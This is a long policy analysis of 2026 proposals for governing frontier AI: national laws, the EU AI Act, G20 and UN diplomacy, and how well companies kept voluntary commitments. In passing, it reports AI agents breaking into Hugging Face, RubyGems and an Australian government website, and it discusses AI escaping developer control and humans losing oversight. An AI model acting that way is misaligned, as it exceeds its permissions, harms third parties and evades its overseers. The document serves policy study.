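The extension to training and internal use is the largest change from the June plan, which concentrated on release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a check at release would have come too late. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, reports that companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could keep sensitive material between themselves, their evaluators and regulators. It adds that the government could stop internal use of a model as well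 as its sale, but only through a defined administrative process.

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a wait before a model helps to build the next one. Researchers could use that time to look for faults the model might pass on. A government agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic will try alone. This fits his argument, since a company that waits loses ground unless its rivals must wait too. Anthropic's own wait will be shorter, so it has yet to show that it can work under the rule it recommends.

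Anthropic has now named a model that will arrive later because of the slowdown. In September, none of the companies calling for a slowdown had done so, and it was fair to object to that. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

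He also rejected the idea that lawsuits could replace regulation. He wrote that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new rules, and that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed. Here he went further than Anthropic's June framework, and probably further than a company seeking a comfortable deal would.

### Legislators and others outside the industry

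Some legislators think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote after Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If nobody can control such a system, a 90-day delay only changes when it arrives. Amodei replies that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and Casar's case rests largely on doubting this.

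Congress has passed little so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more activity after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes normally needed to pass the Senate, partly because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led calls for action.

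But Trump could veto it. Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many. He has more hope for narrower measures, such as protection for employees who report dangers and a duty to report incidents to Congress, and for adding AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

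In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator because it considers the risks to human rights severe. Burnham wants developers to be transparent about risks, report incidents and let independent experts judge how well they manage them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Companies can currently refuse these requests without breaking the law.

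State legislators worry instead that Congress will take away their power to regulate AI without setting federal rules in its place. In 2025 a group of them joined the AI researcher Gary Marcus in opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. They explained in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* that the ban would have applied even if AI systems caused measurable harm and Congress had set no standard. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws, so a federal statute could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

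The states provide most of the binding rules that American developers face. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a report on each frontier model's capabilities and risks. An Illinois law, which Anthropic supported, requires safety audits. California's validation of AI auditors should make it harder for companies to hire unqualified ones.

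How officials carry out these laws matters as much as the wording. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its main safety policy separate. If he is right that companies can do this routinely, a regulator may receive a correct document that has little influence on what engineers do. The problem reaches beyond California, since Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

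### How the European Union does it

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a binding law on frontier models. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

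These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and information, examine a model and require a developer to fix a problem. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

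The same fines apply to a company that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer. When Burnham spoke to Amodei, by contrast, Amodei could decide how much to tell him.

Developers still did much to shape the European system. The Act states the duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with nearly 1,000 participants, and developers met separately with the drafters. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Unlike the Accord, which places no obligations on companies that refuse it, the Act still binds companies that refuse the code, and they must show some other way of complying.

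One serious gap in the law is incident reporting. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A break-in by an AI agent that does little damage may fall outside that definition, although regulators would learn a lot from a report of it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian government website in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be partly responsible. It recommends reading the duty more broadly and giving companies better reasons to report voluntarily, which means even the strictest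 regime depends partly on companies' willingness to report.

### Do developers want law in order to shape it?

Vice-President JD Vance said he found it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging for regulation and compared it to a Trojan horse, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a costly rule can protect large companies from start-ups that cannot afford the same auditors and lawyers. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and its investors would gain from anything that held rivals back.

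The American Conservative adds that the evaluators may not be independent. It reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Any paid auditor has a reason to keep its client happy, and a contract that large makes the reason stronger.

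Amodei responds to the complaint about start-ups by proposing that the rules apply only above a threshold. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. This protects most start-ups, but not one that grows large enough to challenge Anthropic, the kind of competitor an incumbent fears most. Some of his other requests would benefit Anthropic less, since stricter state laws and full liability in court would cost it money along with everyone else.

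A selfish motive doesn't make a proposal wrong, and people with no stake in Anthropic also want binding rules, including some harsher than those Amodei proposes. Suspicion of his motives is a better reason to care who writes the law than to oppose having one. Legislators could adopt his idea of embedded evaluators but have a public agency choose them and pay them from a levy on developers, with little loss to a company that wanted safety.

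### Can a statute keep up?

Amodei concedes that law is slow. He wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a system with the abilities of a country of geniuses. Lawfare adds that many American bills treat AI as a fixed technology and define it in ways that may not fit next year's models. For example, a rule based on computing power misses a dangerous model if somebody finds a way to train it with less.

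Lawmakers usually deal with this by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the details to an agency, which can revise a testing method in months. The European Commission can change the Act's computing threshold without a new law, and the American agency in Amodei's plan could lengthen the waiting period. But this gives officials discretion that they can use to favour one company over another, so Amodei wants limits on the grounds for blocking a model. Companies can revise a voluntary standard faster than an agency can revise its rules, which also lets them weaken it quickly.

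Some duties hardly depend on the technology. A law that protects an engineer who reports a danger, or that requires a company to disclose a break-in by its own agents, would need little rewriting when a new model comes out.

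## The view that countries must agree the rules together

National laws apply within a country's borders, but a model may do damage beyond them. Congress can't regulate a developer in Hangzhou, and Australian law did not prevent OpenAI from breaching an Australian government website in June 2026. Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

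Governments have accepted this premise since at least 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that many of AI's risks are international and that governments should deal with them together.

Competition gives governments another reason to cooperate. A country that makes its developers slow down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. If several countries impose the same delay, none of them bears the disadvantage alone.

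Supporters of international rules disagree about which countries should write them. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have proposed a coalition led by the United States. Andy Burnham wants Britain to broker a much broader agreement. Others propose working through the United Nations or relying on a direct understanding between the United States and China.

### A coalition led by the United States

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, Emmanuel Macron hosted a closed-door lunch for the other leaders and about a dozen technology executives. Donald Trump brought his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio.

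Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman came from the best-known frontier developers, and Alex Wang came from Meta. Macron had also invited executives from Italy, India and Japan, and the heads of smaller companies, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral in France and Aidan Gomez of Cohere in Canada. This suited Macron, who didn't want the discussion to be purely American.

Amodei and Hassabis used the lunch to call for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays what unnamed sources told CNBC. According to one of them, Amodei said members could cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and other critical components, with China left out. He also wanted them to cooperate on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

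Altman proposed an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and analyse impartially what models can do. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a group. Altman's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the other leaders had acknowledged that the United States could take the main role in setting standards. Lehane has an interest in that version of events, and none of those leaders has promised to follow an American standard.

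The best argument for this plan is that the United States has most of what a coalition would need to control. It has most frontier developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also reports a UN panel's estimate that it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Another argument is that a few like-minded countries can agree faster than 193 can.

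A coalition could also reward its members by restricting the best models and chips to countries that adopt its safety standards. That would give other countries a reason to join and members a reason to stay. Few other international proposals on AI offer governments a benefit they would lose by leaving.

But if a coalition left China out, its standards would not cover some of the models that people in its member countries use. China has about 15 per cent of that computing power, and its developers release many models that anyone can download. Amodei's answer is to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips. That requires allies to give up sales, which they don't always want to do. The National reports that a new measure of this kind, which Amodei supports, is meeting opposition in the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML.

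The lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, and their clearest commitments on AI are about children. They promised to seek age-appropriate systems and to act together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure, and sharing information about incidents.

The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier. The omission was strange if the leaders intended to build on the G7's existing work with developers. Two weeks later, Brookings published a response by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, titled *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*.

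The US administration showed that month that it can bring countries together quickly when the subject is trade. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined at its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as favouring a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

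Many signatories wanted to know whether they would keep access to American models. They had reason to ask, because an American export order was keeping two Anthropic models offline while Amodei made his case in Évian. Members of a US-led coalition would depend on a government that can withdraw the coalition's main benefit without consulting them.

### Burnham's offer to broker a deal

Burnham's plan would include China from the start. In September, just before the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. He said Britain's relations with the European Union, the United States and China, along with its technical expertise, could make it an "honest broker". Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, adds that warnings from people who know the technology had made Burnham reconsider,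 although he did not want to be a "doom-monger".

A middle power such as Britain has some advantages as a broker. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, so other countries have less reason to suspect that its proposals are industrial policy. It can also offer knowledge. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, point out that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, though Britain later lost its testing access for a time. Britain also brought together more than 100 experts to write the *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments.

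The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so a deal there would cover nearly all frontier development. But its leaders normally act by consensus, so any one of them can weaken a text. The United States and China, whose companies matter most, also have the most to lose from a strict one.

Burnham's talks with developers inform this diplomacy. Downing Street published the questions he asked Amodei and Hassabis in November but not their replies. Burnham said that his recent conversations with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories suggested that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. The Prime Minister's Office said he has also offered the companies independent evaluation by AISI.

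AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made the technical case for urgency in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November and published the next day at Burnham's request. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quotes both judgements.

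AISI has also measured how quickly models are improving at hacking, a dangerous ability, by giving them tasks of different lengths and recording which ones they finish without help. At first, the length of task they could complete doubled every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026, and that progress has been faster still with the strongest models released since.

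These results are good evidence of how well AI can hack, but weaker evidence of whether it can build its own successors, which requires other skills. AISI warns that people may lose the ability to oversee such systems, a forecast the letter describes as highly uncertain. Burnham's case does not depend on that forecast being right, because a treaty or compact takes so long to negotiate that governments would have to start before anyone could be sure.

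He wants countries to agree on four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for uses such as science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

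The guardrails on disclosure and outside checks are the easiest to turn into duties. For example, a country could require developers to report a break-in by their own agents within a day, and anyone could later find out whether they had. Human control is harder to promise because, if AISI is right about the limits of current methods, no developer yet knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems. A rule could require a company to stop at a certain point, but it couldn't supply the missing technique. The promise that AI will be a force for good is too vague for anyone to judge whether it has been kept.

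Burnham plans to outline his ideas when the G20's leaders meet in Florida later in December, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before then. Britain will then lead the G20 through 2027, and he hopes its leaders will agree the Manchester Compact that November. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. At the rate AISI measured in February, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would more than quadruple in the eleven months between the two summits.

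Some of the work can start sooner. Burnham has opened AISI's expertise to other governments and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. November's Budget added £500 million to a package that covers testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. According to The National, the government has talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which suggests Britain might go ahead with a smaller group if the G20 can't all agree.

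Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants something stronger than a compact. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a multinational treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A treaty binds the countries that ratify it, whereas agreements between G20 leaders are normally political promises. But ratification can take years, and in the United States it requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

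### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III has brought together many of the same companies. He is head of state but not head of government, and can neither regulate a developer nor negotiate on Britain's behalf. In September 2026 he invited people from the AI industry and other fields to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. Jensen Huang attended. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises private discussions on international affairs, then ran further confidential talks.

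The King launched the resulting Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for it to serve people and the environment. They also call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering would not have been possible without the King's "unique convening power", as reported in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

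Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to the launch. They had helped to write the Principles, but the announcement named no signatories. The companies have therefore made a weaker commitment here than they made to Trump in September, when their executives signed a page. Anthropic sent its regional policy head, Liam Booth-Smith, rather than Amodei. Hassabis, the most prominent supporter from the industry, said that AI raises questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone".

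The Principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, though one line comes close to a legal idea: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." A court or legislature would have to decide what share is proportionate. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers now had to put it into practice. To him, this means stating who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and being ready to intervene when something fails.

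A king may find it easier than a prime minister to bring competing companies together, because he cannot regulate them and they risk little by attending. His lack of regulatory power also meant that the meeting couldn't settle much. It may be useful to Burnham mainly because six large companies have publicly associated themselves with human accountability a year before he asks governments to require it.

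### The United Nations

A G20 agreement would still leave out most of the world's governments. On 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva with companies, researchers and civil society groups for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future. Vibe-coding means writing software by telling an AI system roughly what you want.

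The argument for the UN is mainly about legitimacy. People in Kenya or Peru could suffer from a cyber attack or an engineered disease as much as people in California, but neither country has a seat of its own at the G7 or the G20. At a private discussion of the summer's summits that Brookings held in July, more than one participant called Geneva the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the rules.

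Those countries may have wanted different rules from others. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computers and public services. Most other groups put safety first. A poor country may therefore be reluctant to vote for an agreement under which it would restrict AI and get nothing in return.

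Guterres also had evidence to present from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which delivered its first report in Geneva. The panel's 40 members come from every UN region, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel chose not to recommend policies because it thought this would politicise its evidence.

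The dialogue produced little that a developer would notice. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the dialogue abstract, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Two months later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed a more powerful UN body, the Security Council, and told it that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no obligations, but the Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, which no other international body discussed here can do. However, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could act on AI only if Washington and Beijing had already agreed.

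By 28 September a group of heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted faster action. Its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), called for pressure on developers rather than waiting for governments to finish negotiating, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*.

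### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power that the UN panel counted. They could therefore settle most of what matters at the frontier, and an agreement between them would make it much easier to agree a G20 or UN text. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when a downloadable model causes an incident.

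Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step that month. On 25 September, after their summit, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Beijing's statement the next day called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither announcement required developers to test or delay a model.

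Jeffrey Prescott thought the summit was a missed opportunity. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, he faulted both governments and the AI industry for preferring ceremony to action. A channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents is still worth having, because a phone call could prevent retaliation for an accident. If AI agents attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate or came from a system that had escaped its developer's control.

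Metreweli, the chief of MI6, wants crisis hotlines between China and the West. She thinks the two sides could also agree on incident reporting and on how to test models, without having to "agree on everything". Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, quotes her as saying that the Chinese government "has a valuable voice". A hotline would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

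#### China's leaders and their developers

Chinese developers have much less room to bargain with their government than American ones do. A Chinese founder who disagrees with Xi Jinping has little hope of winning a lawsuit against the government, and can't wait for a friendlier administration. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment, much of which concerns political content. China's leaders also meet founders in person. In February 2025, Xi invited a group of entrepreneurs to a symposium in Beijing, including Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek.

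The Chinese government mainly wants companies and public bodies at home to adopt AI, and it presents China abroad as an open partner. Safety has some place in this policy, and Chinese AI law now includes the categories of risk used in international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction. The experts at the Brookings discussion disagreed about whether officials would take catastrophic risks seriously only once they saw AI that matches human abilities in general, or whether recent American models and policies had already begun to change their minds. Chinese AI companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, and commercial pressure has led some of them to release models in stages rather than openly all at once.

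Xi's and Trump's relationships with their countries' developers would affect how well an agreement worked. Xi could probably make Chinese developers follow one, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Trump has fewer legal powers over American developers, although journalists, courts and Congress would make it harder for them to cheat unnoticed. The United States would therefore have good reason to worry about hidden violations, and China about weak enforcement.

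#### The organisation China proposes

China is also building its own international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, the likely headquarters. China describes the organisation as a way for countries to share innovation, develop their own capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap".

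The Chinese organisation is closer to a development agency than a safety regulator, and it answers the request for help that governments sent to Geneva. No Western country has signed, and few African ones have. Some Brookings experts called it an exercise in optics and noted that China has so far done more for poorer countries by releasing free models than through diplomatic promises. Governments may end up choosing between Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, neither of which was created mainly to make frontier models safe.

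### If Washington refuses

The Trump administration opposes new international institutions for AI, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the developers that matter. Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in February, and the Carolina Principles stress national sovereignty. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". Burnham can chair the G20's meetings in 2027, but he can't force Trump to sign an agreement.

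Supporters can reply that Trump agreed to a dialogue with Xi, so he seems to dislike international bodies more than international agreements. They can also point to Burnham, who has stressed that the president acknowledges some of AI's risks. A compact could also work without a new institution if each country's own testing body adopted the same methods and shared its results. That would fit most of what Kratsios has said about sovereignty, although it would give nobody the power to stop an American release.

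Other governments could also act through their own markets. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the software company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The European Union already sets conditions for access to its market. Britain's market is smaller, and a developer might respond by launching its models there late or not at all, so a threat to restrict access would be more credible if several countries made it together. Even then, it would work better on models that companies want to sell than on those they keep for internal use, which pose much of the current danger.

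### Companies at the leaders' table

Executives took part in the leaders' summit at Évian, and the practice is becoming routine. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. They include the presidents of Rwanda and Estonia, Jensen Huang, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which companies and governments can easily agree on. The arrangement would be more troubling if the commission began to discuss limits on the companies' own models.

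A company that helps write international rules can present its commercial interests as safety concerns. Amodei may sincerely believe that China should not have advanced chips, but a coalition that excluded China would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Voters can't easily judge the advice he gives when the lunch is private and reported by unnamed sources.

Leaders still need to hear what these companies know about their unreleased models, but a government can take their evidence without giving them a share in the decision. The UN's scientific panel similarly separates facts from recommendations, and Burnham's calls with Amodei and Hassabis are consistent with this approach as long as ministers write the compact. Publishing a record of what each company asked for would help. Including more outsiders may also be better than including fewer, since most of the groups that put safety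 first in the Geneva consultation were not governments.

### Principles without checks

International texts on AI have accumulated since 2023, but none of those described here gives inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. The Next Web notes that the G7's work has produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules. A government can endorse human control in Miami and still place no limits on its developers. An unenforceable agreement could even do harm if careful countries kept to it while others only pretended to.

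Metreweli defends principles by arguing that regulation will always lag behind the technology, so companies and governments need a shared standard in the meantime. Vague texts can also be made firmer. Once countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, they can pass laws that require reporting and have their own courts enforce the penalties, without a world regulator. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

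AISI's standards will show how strict Burnham wants the rules to be. If they specify which tests a model must pass, who runs them and what happens after a failure, other governments will be able to tell whether a developer has complied. But negotiators tend to remove those details when they need twenty governments to sign. In 2027, Burnham may have to choose between a weak compact with Trump and Xi and a stricter one that covers far fewer frontier developers.

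## Do developers keep promises made to governments?

People who trust voluntary commitments and people who want them written into law disagree partly about whether developers keep their promises to governments. Two sets of promises are old enough to check. Seven companies made the first to President Biden in July 2023, and sixteen made the second to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. In 2026 some of the same companies also faced expensive choices about safety, which are harder to fake than a policy document.

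### Why a company might keep its word

Breaking a promise can cost a company money even if no regulator can fine it. A bank choosing an AI supplier wants to know that the supplier does what it claims, and a plaintiff can use a broken public promise in court after an accident. Economists have studied the same behaviour in companies that cut pollution voluntarily. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives from earlier research, including avoiding future liability, heading off boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company that can meet a high standard cheaply may also volunteer for it in the hope that the government will impose it on rivals who can't, and JD Vance suspects AI companies of something similar.

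The most important motive in dealings with a president or prime minister is to forestall a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a three-step game. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organising and campaigning for regulation. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard.

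Companies can therefore avoid a law by voluntarily giving people enough of what they want that campaigning for the rest isn't worthwhile. This restraint will usually be weaker than the law would have been, but both sides can still be better off because they avoid a political fight. The economists also tested the idea on toxic emissions in American states, and found that companies cut emissions more where higher membership of conservation groups suggested a stronger threat of regulation.

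To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 and a law would cost it 40. The chance of a law is 50 per cent without the safeguard and 20 per cent with it. In the second pair of rows, the public has lost interest and a law is unlikely either way.

| Invented case | Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law | Cost of the safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
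| Strong threat, no safeguard | 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Strong threat, safeguard | 20% | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Weak threat, no safeguard | 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Weak threat, safeguard | 4% | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |

While the threat is strong, the safeguard leaves the developer better off by 2. Once the threat fades, keeping the safeguard makes the developer 7.6 worse off than dropping it. This calculation does not account for the fact that the safeguard works as well as before, or that the danger it guards against may have grown.

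By the same reasoning, a developer can do better with a cheap promise than with a real safeguard. If a vague pledge costs 1 and cuts the chance of a law from 50 to 35 per cent, the developer's total expected cost falls to 15, compared with 18 for the safeguard, even though the pledge persuades legislators only half as well. Americans could look up how much toxic waste a factory released, but they have no comparable figures for AI laboratories, so legislators may find it hard to tell the pledge from the safeguard.

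Companies also have a reason to leave the effort to each other. Suppose a new law would cost each of six developers 40, and each developer can spend 10 on a safeguard that lowers the chance of the law passing by 5 percentage points. If all six act, each spends 10 and reduces its expected loss by 12. But a developer's own safeguard accounts for only 2 of that 12, so it does best if the other five act and it does not. When companies sign together at the White House, each can see that its rivals have made promises, but the signing doesn't show whether they later act on them.

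### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to Biden. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the promises in place, and Congress has passed no such regulation, so the promises nominally still apply.

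The July version was narrower than the ceremony suggested. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that merely matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford have made the most thorough check of whether companies kept their promises to the White House. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For the promise to protect model weights, the researchers used three indicators, looking for evidence that a company kept its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access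 to staff who needed it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the group that signed in September averaged 45, although Inflection, one of the original seven, scored only 37. The averages for each promise varied even more.

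| What the companies promised | Average score of 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including privacy and harm to children | 55% |
| Share information on dangers with governments and each other | 53% |
| Red-team models, meaning try deliberately to make them misbehave | 35% |
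| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The averages differ because they score Palantir at zero in one place and 100 per cent in another. Either way, ten of the other fifteen companies scored zero.

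A zero here doesn't prove that a company has poor security. Public reporting was the only promise that required publication, and a developer with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to meet each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping a thief. The low score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know it exists, and eight companies showed no evidence of one.

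Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies that make no images or audio received full marks for labelling them, which raised the average to 92 per cent. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies received credit for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a model would do anyway. All 16 also received credit for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to test their models.

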